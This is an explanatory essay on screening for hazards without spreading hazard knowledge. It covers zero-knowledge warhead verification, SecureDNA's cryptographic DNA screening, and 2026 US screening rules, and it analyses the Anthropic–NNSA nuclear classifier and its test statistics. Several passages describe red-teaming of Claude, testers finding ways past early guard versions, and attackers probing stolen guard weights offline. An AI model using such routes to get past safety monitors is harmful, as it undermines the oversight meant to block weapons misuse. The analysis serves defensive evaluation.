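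"No match" can mean that a sample is harmless or that nobody has listed what it contains, and the inspector can't tell which from the screen. Emilio Segrè realised that Oak Ridge was in danger because he happened to see a container that nobody had mentioned. Blinding deliberately prevents such chance discoveries. An AI guard has a similar weakness if its training examples leave out a type of hazard. Because it judges by resemblance, it may still catch hazards similar to its examples, but it will also flag harmless messages that resemble those examples.

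### Information barriers

When a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, other countries will want evidence that the warheads are real and not dummies. The simplest way to provide it would be to open one in front of foreign inspectors, but that would show them how to build one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons promise not to help other states acquire them, and states without them promise not to seek that help. Hoibraten (2011) lists these obligations and national security as limits on what any inspection may reveal.

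Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, worked together on a method for inspecting the dismantling of warheads. Hoibraten calls it the first collaboration of its kind. They practised on a notional warhead, with Norway playing the weapon state and Britain supplying the inspectors. Swapping roles kept real British secrets out of the exercise and let each side experience the other's worries. In December 2008 the two teams negotiated the rules and the inspectors toured the mock facilities. In June 2009 the inspectors returned to monitor the dismantling, and the teams held the first field test of two prototype information barriers they had designed jointly, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

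In its simplest form, as the UK government describes it, an *information barrier* processes a measuring device's data so that inspectors need not see them. The inspectors might see only a green light if an item meets the agreed criteria and a red light if it does not.

Both sides have to trust the box. The host may fear that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. Joint design helps because each side knows what should be inside, but whenever one side has had the box to itself, the other must establish that it is still the same box. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify, which may reduce confidence in the whole agreement. Britain and Norway nevertheless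 continued working on barriers, on controlling inspectors' access, and on how much confidence the whole process gives, as the UK-Norway Initiative (2015) reports.

### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier has to hide a measurement that the machine has already made. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) proposed a measurement that contains no secret if the host is honest. They borrowed the idea from the *zero-knowledge proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in cryptography in the 1980s. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a claim is true without sharing anything else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

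The claim to prove here is that a test item is the same as a reference item, which both sides accept as a genuine warhead. A machine fires neutrons through the item at an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image, as in an X-ray. The host cannot let inspectors see that image. Before the measurement, the host therefore secretly loads each detector with the complement of the count it expects from a genuine item. The detectors contain tiny droplets that neutrons turn into lasting bubbles, so the host can put bubbles in beforehand. If N is the agreed total for every detector:

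preload = N − expected count

total = preload + measured count = N + (measured count − expected count)

If the item is genuine, the last bracket is zero and every detector shows N. The calculations in Glaser and Goldston (2015) use a maximum count of 5,000. The other figures in this example, which has only three detectors, are invented. The dummy lacks some material in front of detector 2, so more neutrons get through there.

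| Detector | Host's preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Dummy adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 5,700 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 2,600 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 5,000 |

With a genuine item, the inspector sees 5,000 three times and learns nothing about the shape inside. With a dummy, the extra 700 at detector 2 exposes the fake and reveals something about how it differs from a warhead, so a host gives away information only by cheating.

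Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by the square root of the average, or about 71 for an average of 5,000. A difference of 700 is far larger than that, but a difference of 50 would be indistinguishable from chance. If the inspector rejected any item with a reading that differed from 5,000 by more than three times the typical variation, the false-positive rate with three detectors would be about 0.8%.

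The scatter could also leak the secret. If the host loaded exactly 3,800 bubbles into detector 1, only the count of 1,200 neutrons from the item would vary, with a scatter of about 35. At detector 2, the count of 3,400 neutrons would have a scatter of about 58. An inspector who repeated the measurement many times could work out the expected counts from the scatter at each detector. The host avoids this by letting the preload vary at random as neutron counts do. The total then has a scatter of 71 at every detector, however the host divided it.

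A dishonest host could still prepare a second array to suit the dummy, with 900 at detector 2, so that 900 + 4,100 makes 5,000. To counter this, the host must load two arrays before the inspector chooses at random which goes on the reference item and which on the test item. If the second array goes on the dummy, the cheating is not detected. Otherwise, the dummy shows 5,700 and the genuine reference item shows 4,300. The host therefore has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and a one in 32 chance over five rounds with fresh arrays. That gives a detection rate of about 97%, in line with the 95% confidence after five rounds that Glaser and Goldston quote.

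The protocol proves only that two items match, so two identical dummies would pass. Inspectors need some other reason to believe the reference item is a real warhead, perhaps that they picked it themselves from a deployed missile. The host must also guard the preloaded arrays, because anyone who read one before use would get the negative of a secret image, which is as useful as the image.

Most of the early evidence came from simulation. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* simulated cases in which a host had removed material from the test item, and found that the method could distinguish items well while revealing nothing. In September 2014 Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise to explore the method's merits for arms control. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and his colleagues later compared physical objects without revealing sensitive information about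 them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

### The Libyan weapon drawings

Inspectors sometimes come across secrets that no machine can check for them. Hart and Kile recount in *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya publicly gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December 2003. Libya admitted to the IAEA that in late 2001 or early 2002 a foreign source had given it documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon, and said it had never tried to find out whether they were credible.

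Someone had to read Libya's nuclear weapon documents to judge how far its programme had got. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had put the drawings "under our seal", according to CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*. Only inspectors from countries that already had nuclear weapons are said to have handled them, though published confirmation is hard to find. Such a rule would have kept design knowledge away from most of the agency's staff, who come from countries without such weapons. It would also have made the agency and its other members rely on the judgement of people trained by a handful of governments.

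The secrecy also did lasting harm. Kelley (2023) notes that the public record of the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya contains only very general summaries, without details of how inspectors did the work or what tools they used. Future inspectors facing the same problems can't learn from those details either. A vetted group that never writes down its methods for outsiders has to train its successors in person, and loses the knowledge if it waits too long.

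### SecureDNA's screening protocol

Biologists order DNA by sending a company its sequence in a text file. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes from inside the industry how a responsible supplier checks these orders. The supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

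When a DNA order is screened, the customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, and the list of hazards it is checked against may, like a classification guide, need protecting too. Photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes don't have the second problem, because their detection rule would be of little use to a forger. A list of biological hazards is more sensitive, and it has to grow as researchers discover new threats.

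SecureDNA, a free screening system, lets the supplier and the list's owners compare their data without revealing it to each other. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), an independent review, describes the method, which cryptographers call a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. The supplier's software cuts an order into short stretches and uses a fixed public rule to turn each one into a number h. *Keyservers* under independent authorities each hold a piece of a secret key k. Another server stores the hazard list only in scrambled form, with each hazard's number raised to the power k.

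Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. The toy version below uses 23 as the prime and 7 as the key, which two keyservers hold as 2 and 5. With these numbers, powers repeat every 11 steps. The scrambled list contains two hazards, stored as 8 and 13.

| Step | Formula | Toy calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier turns a stretch of DNA into a number | h | 4 |
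| The supplier blinds it with a random number r, here 3 | B = h^r | 4^3 = 64, remainder 18 |
| Each keyserver applies its share of the key | B^k₁ and B^k₂ | 18^2 leaves 2; 18^5 leaves 3 |
| The supplier multiplies the replies | B^k₁ × B^k₂ = B^k | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The supplier removes the blinding with s, chosen so that r × s leaves 1 when divided by 11 | (B^k)^s = h^k | s = 4; 6^4 leaves 8 |
| The list server looks for the result in its scrambled list | Is h^k on the list? | 8 is on the list, so it flags the order |

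The fifth step works because raising a number to the power r and then to the power s takes it once round the cycle and back to where it started, so only the key's effect remains. If the supplier had chosen 5 as its random number, it would have sent the keyservers 12 instead of 18 but still ended with 8. A harmless stretch whose number was 9 would have ended as 4, which is not on the list.

The keyservers receive only 18. Any of the ten numbers in the cycle besides 1 could have produced 18 with some choice of r, so 18 doesn't reveal which one the order started from. The supplier learns whether the order matches but never has the key or the list. The list server receives only scrambled numbers. With a prime as small as 23, anyone could undo the scrambling by trying every key, but real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible.

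Splitting the key resembles the split knowledge that protects a safe combination, except that the holders never need to put the pieces back together. In the toy version, both keyservers have to answer. SecureDNA uses a method called Shamir secret sharing, which can let a chosen number of servers do the work if others are offline. When two shares are enough, the key can be pictured as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share as another point on the line. Any two shares fix the line, but a single share leaves every crossing possible. A thief with a stolen copy of the scrambled list would also need enough key shares from separate organisations to test guesses against it.

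The reviewers also found weaknesses in the engineering around this core. A more basic limit is that the final step recognises only exact matches, so the experts who maintain the list must decide beforehand which versions of a hazard to include. The protocol cannot keep the hazard knowledge from these experts, who still hold it in readable form.

An AI guard can't work this way, because a person can phrase the same dangerous request in countless ways. But AI developers could use a similar protocol to compare exact items, such as the payment details of customers they have banned. Two companies could find out that they had banned the same person without showing each other their customer lists.

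### Managed access through IBBIS

Sometimes the hazardous material is a study of the detectors. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well DNA-screening software detects proteins designed by AI. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they sent AI-generated sequences to four developers of screening software. The software at first missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers updated it, each version missed only a few per cent.

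The researchers used the prediction software OpenFold to judge which of their designs would fold into working proteins, so the detection rates refer to likely hazards, not proven ones. The improvement was also measured on sequences the developers had been able to study. Experts who commented for the Science Media Centre noted that the screening software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting unknown ones remains a major challenge. The OPCW's database had a similar limit before Salisbury.

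Other researchers need the data to check the study and build better software, but the same data would show which designs got past screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team therefore arranged tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Anyone can read the paper. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that researchers who want the more sensitive material, such as the AI-generated sequences, apply to IBBIS, which decides who has a legitimate need for it.

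IBBIS applies the need-to-know principle without the backing of a state. It can ask applicants who they are and what they plan to do, but, like an AI developer vetting its own staff, it has no legal powers to check their answers, and no secrecy law punishes a recipient who leaks. It can, however, accept a good researcher from any country, which a national clearance system usually can't. Having a third party decide also spares the researchers from judging requests from their own rivals.

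Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose similar tiers for AI tools used in biology. They argue that managed access gives the provider a basis for overseeing approved users, as well as a way to keep others out. The use of a data file is harder to oversee because an approved user can copy the file and work offline. When a tool runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and end access.

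### American screening rules in late 2026

American rules on DNA screening changed while the standard was in dispute. Under a 2024 federal framework, suppliers to federally funded researchers had to check orders but could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were also due to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if those sequences resemble nothing on a government list. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

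Screening for function would address the weakness of fixed lists, but it requires different expertise. Software can compare a sequence with a list without anyone at the supplier knowing why an entry is there, whereas predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do in the body requires some of the knowledge needed to design such sequences.

On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, known as NSTM-6. The policy came 15 months after the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will test the screening software. Two bills in Congress would go further. One, S. 3741, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January, would have the Commerce Department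 require gene synthesis providers generally to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose orders it covers | Federally funded researchers | Federally funded life scientists | Gene synthesis customers generally |
| What suppliers check | Each stretch of 200 letters, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 letters or more, and the customer | Orders and customers, under rules from the Commerce Department |
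| Who tests the software | Suppliers chose their own | NIST | NIST would host a place to test biosecurity tools |
| Status in November 2026 | Replaced | Starting in phases, in full force from October 2027 | Before Congress |

The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. They will have to refuse any job an approved screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

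The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers that want American business may adopt American rules without a treaty. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse of DNA harder and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening only one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

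Sentinel Bio, a fund that supports DNA security work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of them to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add a goal they call "strategic ambiguity", meaning that attackers should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. That goal partly conflicts with the new policy, since federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers the government has certified.

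NIST must write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for deciding what belongs on it, and test suppliers by simulating attacks. This will be the most sensitive job, because NIST's staff will know both what the detectors look for and how often they fail, which few people at any one supplier could know. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, is unsure whether the money will arrive in time for the work NIST must do before October 2027.

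## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

NIST will hold most of the sensitive knowledge about DNA screening itself. In contrast, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic, the private company that develops the Claude models, each held part of the sensitive knowledge behind their guard against questions about nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts know which questions are worrying, but secrecy rules limit what they can explain. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but it has to protect its users' data. The two announced the guard, which Anthropic calls a classifier, in August 2025.

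### Who knew what at each step

In April 2024, NNSA staff began to *red-team* Claude, or attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses. They wanted to know whether someone could misuse it to develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the pilot started with Claude 3 Sonnet, later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to end in February 2025. The staff worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used in one before.

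The secure setting let the testers use what they knew. A question about one detail of a design can reveal that the detail matters, so a weapons expert could not safely type it into the public version of Claude. The experts could also tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, which Anthropic's uncleared staff could not do. Because the subject was sensitive, Anthropic did not publish the findings.

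After about a year of this, according to Anthropic, NNSA drew on its red-teaming to give the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Like an exporter who receives an "is informed" letter, Anthropic can act on the list without seeing the evidence behind it. The list presumably leaves out anything that would reveal material in Sigma 20, the compartment for improvised bomb designs, even where that would have made the best indicator.

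Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a guard, which the company compares to an email spam filter. They then had to test it without real examples, because NNSA could not share secret ones and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

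Anthropic ran the prompts through the guard and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic revised the guard in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

| Step | What NNSA knew | What Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Claude | Weapons secrets, its own questions and Claude's answers | How it had built Claude, and at least some of the findings |
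| Writing the indicators | The indicators and the reasons for them | The indicators |
| Building the guard | The indicators it had supplied | The indicators and the guard |
| Writing test prompts | Its own examples | Those examples and all the artificial prompts |
| Checking and revising | The guard's results and the reasons for its own verdicts | The guard's results and NNSA's verdicts |
| Running the guard on real traffic | What Anthropic chose to report | Users' conversations and the guard's flags |

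Parts of the table are inferred, because neither side has published a full record. For example, Anthropic may have had a few cleared employees who saw more than their colleagues.

The arrangement limits what a thief could take from either side. Someone who broke into Anthropic might get the indicators, the prompts and the guard, which would show what worries NNSA but not the bomb designs behind that worry. NNSA's verdicts reveal a little more, since each one confirms that a certain kind of question is or isn't dangerous. The Department of Energy forbids its staff to comment on published claims for much the same reason. But a verdict on a whole prompt is much vaguer than one on a single fact, and NNSA could decline to judge any prompt too close to a secret.

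The drawback is that nobody except any cleared employees at Anthropic could compare real conversations with the secret knowledge. If a user asked a question that only a weapons designer would find alarming, and no indicator covered it, Anthropic could read it without recognizing the danger, and the experts at NNSA who would recognize it would never see it. Information was similarly split between Washington and Admiral Kimmel before Pearl Harbor.

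### What 300 prompts can show

In the test, the guard detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate is the miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

3.8% = 5.2% × share of harmful prompts

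share of harmful prompts = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 = about 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the guard missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The overall accuracy of 96.2% therefore applies only to a test in which nearly three in four prompts were harmful. A guard that never flagged anything would have been 27% accurate on this test, but it would be 99.99% accurate on real conversations if only one in 10,000 were harmful.

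False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported that the guard had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, then corrected this to 5.2% of harmful conversations labelled as harmless. The difference is large for a chemistry or physics teacher using Claude, because only the first kind of error flags harmless conversations.

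The clean result on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only about 81 of them. If the guard wrongly flagged a share *f* of harmless prompts, the chance that it would get through 81 without an error is

(1 − f)^81

This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.6%, so at the usual 95% confidence the test rules out a false-positive rate above 3.6%, but not one of 2% or 3%. By a similar calculation, the detection rate could be between about 91% and 97%.

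A false-positive rate of 3.6% would matter a great deal because very few people who ask about nuclear subjects want to build a bomb. Suppose Claude's users had a million conversations on such subjects, 100 of them harmful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the same base-rate problem as polygraph screening. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the guard would catch about 95 of the 100.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Chance that a flagged conversation is harmful | Harmless test prompts needed, with no errors, to rule out a higher rate |
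|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 36,000 | About 1 in 380 | About 81 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 2 | About 30,000 |

Anthropic wrote that the test suggested the guard would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test could not show that, even if the guard rarely flags such discussions. A bigger test would help, and a language model can easily write 30,000 harmless prompts. But someone at NNSA would still have to confirm the labels, which would take one expert more than twelve working weeks at a minute each. Checking only a sample would be quicker, but the remaining labels would have to be taken on trust.

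The artificial prompts may also have been easier than real ones. Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas real conversations were "more complex and surprising". The company also revised the guard after each round of feedback, and its published account doesn't make clear whether it reused the same prompts for the final score. If it did, the guard had in effect been tuned to the prompts it was tested on.

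### News about the Middle East

Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, alongside its other safeguards. Soon afterwards, events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, and people asked Claude about them. The classifier flagged some of these conversations as possible attempts at misuse, although the users were only following current events.

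A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected the mistake. It reviews several flagged conversations together, and the summaries supplied context that each conversation lacked on its own. One question about a country's enrichment plant might come from a student, a journalist or someone with worse intentions. If many people ask similar questions in the week of an air strike, they are more likely to be reacting to the news.

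The episode shows that a guard's false-positive rate can change even if the guard stays the same, because the rate depends on what people ask. An artificial test written before a crisis cannot include the questions the crisis will prompt.

Adding a second step also has a cost, because a harmful conversation now has to get through both. If the summaries wrongly cleared one in 20 of the harmful conversations that the guard had caught, the combined detection rate would be

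94.8% × 95% = about 90%

The real figure could be better or worse, and Anthropic has given no rate for the two steps together. Grouping conversations probably also takes time. Anthropic says the guard can identify worrying queries in real time but describes its use as monitoring, so a user may already have an answer before the second step finishes. That is acceptable if the aim is to find and ban people who misuse the service, but less so if one answer could do serious harm.

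Anthropic also got an unplanned test of the classifier. Members of its own red team were carrying out routine attacks on Claude without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged their deliberately worrying prompts. The result is more convincing because they didn't know they were testing it. But their prompts were meant to be worrying, while a careful person with a real plan would try to look harmless. Anthropic also didn't report how many prompts the team sent or how many, if any, the classifier missed.

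Anthropic concluded that the guard works well on real conversations. It has good evidence that the guard catches some harmful requests and that the second step clears some false alarms. But it cannot measure the detection rate in real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unflagged.

### Whether a model without secrets needs a guard

Anthropic is not known to have filtered nuclear weapons information out of Claude's training data. As far as Claude's developers know, it learned from public text and licensed data. Government secrecy had already kept bomb designs in the laboratories and off the web pages that Anthropic's crawler collects.

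A sceptic could therefore ask what the guard protects. If Claude knows no secrets, the experts who spent a year probing it had few to extract, and their failure to do so would not show that they had tried every dangerous line of questioning. Their indicators might also be weak, because any drawn from common knowledge will match many students' questions, and any drawn from secret knowledge may be too sensitive to share.

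Anthropic argues that nuclear reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, and that more capable models might give users dangerous technical help. This argument doesn't depend on Claude knowing secrets. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article on the blog of CITP, a Princeton University research centre, describes how the undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Dobson and Selden had done much the same at Livermore in the 1960s.

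Those cases only partly answer the objection, because neither design was built. A generator that explains textbook physics well may save a would-be bomb maker some months of library research without helping them get uranium. NNSA still had reason to care, because a capable generator might supply the kind of reading list that reviewers redacted from the Nth Country reports.

The Atomic Energy Act made the Livermore physicists' design secret as soon as they wrote it down. Under the same rule, a generator might produce a secret by combining public facts. If the guard flagged such an answer, the Anthropic employee who opened the alert could be reading nuclear weapons data without a clearance. NNSA would be the natural place to send it, but the point of using artificial prompts was to avoid sending users' conversations there. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has explained publicly what it would do.

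The sceptic's case against the test is stronger than the case against the guard. The prompts came from NNSA's examples, so a high score shows that Anthropic built what NNSA described, but it is little evidence about dangers that NNSA left off the list. Red-teaming an older model has the same limit, because a newer model may have abilities that the older one lacked. Both are reasons to repeat the exercise with each new model, which requires NNSA and Anthropic to stay on good terms.

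### The order of February 2026

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Defense Department wanted unrestricted use of Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute did not concern the nuclear classifier. On 4 March the department formally named the company a supply chain risk, which stops the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations (Arms Control Today, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

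The order also applied to the weapons laboratories. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Agencies had six months to phase out Claude. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology.

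The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the guard, which runs on the company's own traffic and doesn't need government computers. But NNSA staff can hardly red-team Claude without using it. If the cooperation stopped, the indicators would stay as they were in 2025 while the models improved. The published record doesn't show whether the cooperation stopped. NNSA's general role is better documented. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page, says that the agency leads the government's testing of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk.

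Anthropic's own documents give little sign of what came next. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and lists evaluations for those, but none specifically for nuclear weapons. The company may still be testing for nuclear risk without publishing the results, as it did in 2024, but the document doesn't show whether it is.

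It is also unclear whether other developers have adopted the guard. Anthropic said at the launch that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. Copying the software may be easy, but a company would need its own agreement with NNSA to update the indicators or to have someone with access to the secrets check its results. That gives the agency a say in how well any American developer can guard against nuclear misuse, and a political quarrel with one company could leave that company's users, and everyone else, with an outdated guard.

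Anthropic has meanwhile sought its own weapons expert. *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian report by Mediafax that relays the BBC, describes the company's advertisement for a specialist in chemical weapons or explosives who also knows about dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This specialist could judge many alerts without asking the government, but only using what an employee without access to nuclear secrets is allowed to know.

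## Guard models in 2026: who holds the hazard knowledge and how many people it takes

The weapons specialist Anthropic advertised for would work with hazard knowledge that already exists in several places. A guard needs written rules, examples labelled harmful or harmless, and *weights*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned in training. Once it is running, it also produces logs of the conversations it flagged. The people who build and test it remember what it catches and misses.

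### Where the knowledge sits

Anthropic describes its guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of a fuller internal document. It has since explained what it showed government testers, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and how it handles stored conversations, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI covers some of the same topics in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about a generator it released in September 2026.

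| Where it sits | Who can see it | What the developers say about protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule texts | Policy staff and government testers | Anthropic keeps its detailed account of likely attackers internal |
| Labelled examples | Staff and experts who write or check them | Anthropic's report has nothing on storage or access |
| Guard weights | Engineers, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Both describe protecting the generator's weights, without mentioning the guard's |
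| Logs of flagged conversations | The developer's reviewers or the customer's | Anthropic keeps conversations with its newest models for 30 days and will let business customers store them |
| Experts' and testers' memories | The people themselves | Anthropic's report describes no checks on them |

The second column is partly guesswork, because neither company publishes its access lists.

Anthropic's rule text, which it calls a *constitution*, says in plain language what the guard should allow and block. A language model writes training examples from it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. That rule reveals nothing secret, because the schedules are public. A more detailed rule could show which steps in a process matter, like an entry in a classification guide. Someone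 who stole the rules could also use a capable language model to write new examples from them and build a rough copy of the guard.

OpenAI has released a guard model that keeps the rules apart from the weights. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, anyone can download the model, and the business using it supplies the rules when it wants a message judged. The business can keep its rules secret and change them without retraining the model. But the weights must contain enough general knowledge to apply whatever rules a business supplies, so some of the knowledge needed to recognize hazards is already public.

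Anthropic's own examples are probably the most revealing. Researchers leave the worst questions out of the hazardous-knowledge tests they publish, so Anthropic did not expect its guard to block everything in those tests. The guard blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers on one public test and 72.3% on another, but 100% of those from Anthropic's own trial of help with a biological attack. For another test, a biology expert wrote 25 questions of the kind Anthropic expects a real attacker to ask. Staff disguised them in known ways to make about 10,000 test items, and the guard blocked 99.7% of those items.

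Someone who stole a guard's weights could test messages on a private copy until one got through, without risking an account. Anyone can already do this with published guards such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, both listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Anthropic counts theft of Claude's weights as a threat and relies on security controls to prevent it, and OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts who can open them. A guard is a less tempting target than a generator because it gives verdicts rather than instructions, but a guard built from a general language model may contain much more knowledge than its verdicts reveal.

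The logs can contain hazardous text and a customer's private business. Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5, because a careful attacker may spread a project over many sessions and accounts. Customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, since they work under rules about who may read legal files or drug-safety reports. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that these customers will be able to store the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will check the logs for misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, not to Anthropic's. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

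Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these customers' reviewers are already cleared and trained to handle the material. But their clearance covers the customer's secrets. A bank's security officer is well placed to notice the use of a stolen login, but much less so to judge a flagged question about a virus. The person who asked the question may also be a colleague, or even the reviewer. The arrangement is due to start in phases later in the autumn. Until it is ready, Anthropic will not retain eligible customers' conversations with two recent models, which presumably leaves only the checks it can make while a conversation is running.

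Some people outside Anthropic also know the guard's weaknesses. Experts, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, advised the company on how attackers might proceed. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received far more information and access, including versions of Claude without safeguards, the guard's design, its known weaknesses and a list of specific prohibited requests. They could also see the score the guard gave each attempt. They found several ways past early versions of the guard, and one led Anthropic to redesign it.

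Anthropic says this access let the testers aim at the most valuable targets instead of searching blindly. A tester who decided to help an attacker could use the access the same way. Other developers work with the two institutes too, so a few civil servants may know how to get past several companies' guards. NIST will be in a similar position when it tests DNA-screening software.

### Who writes the rules and reads the flags

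In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic describes a team that includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Outside experts test its policies, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. Because a model writes the training examples, few people have to compose hazardous text, but someone still has to check that the examples are right. Neither Anthropic's safeguards report nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the precautions for that model, gives the number of people who write rules, label examples or review flags, or how many of them know enough biology or weapons chemistry to judge a hard case.

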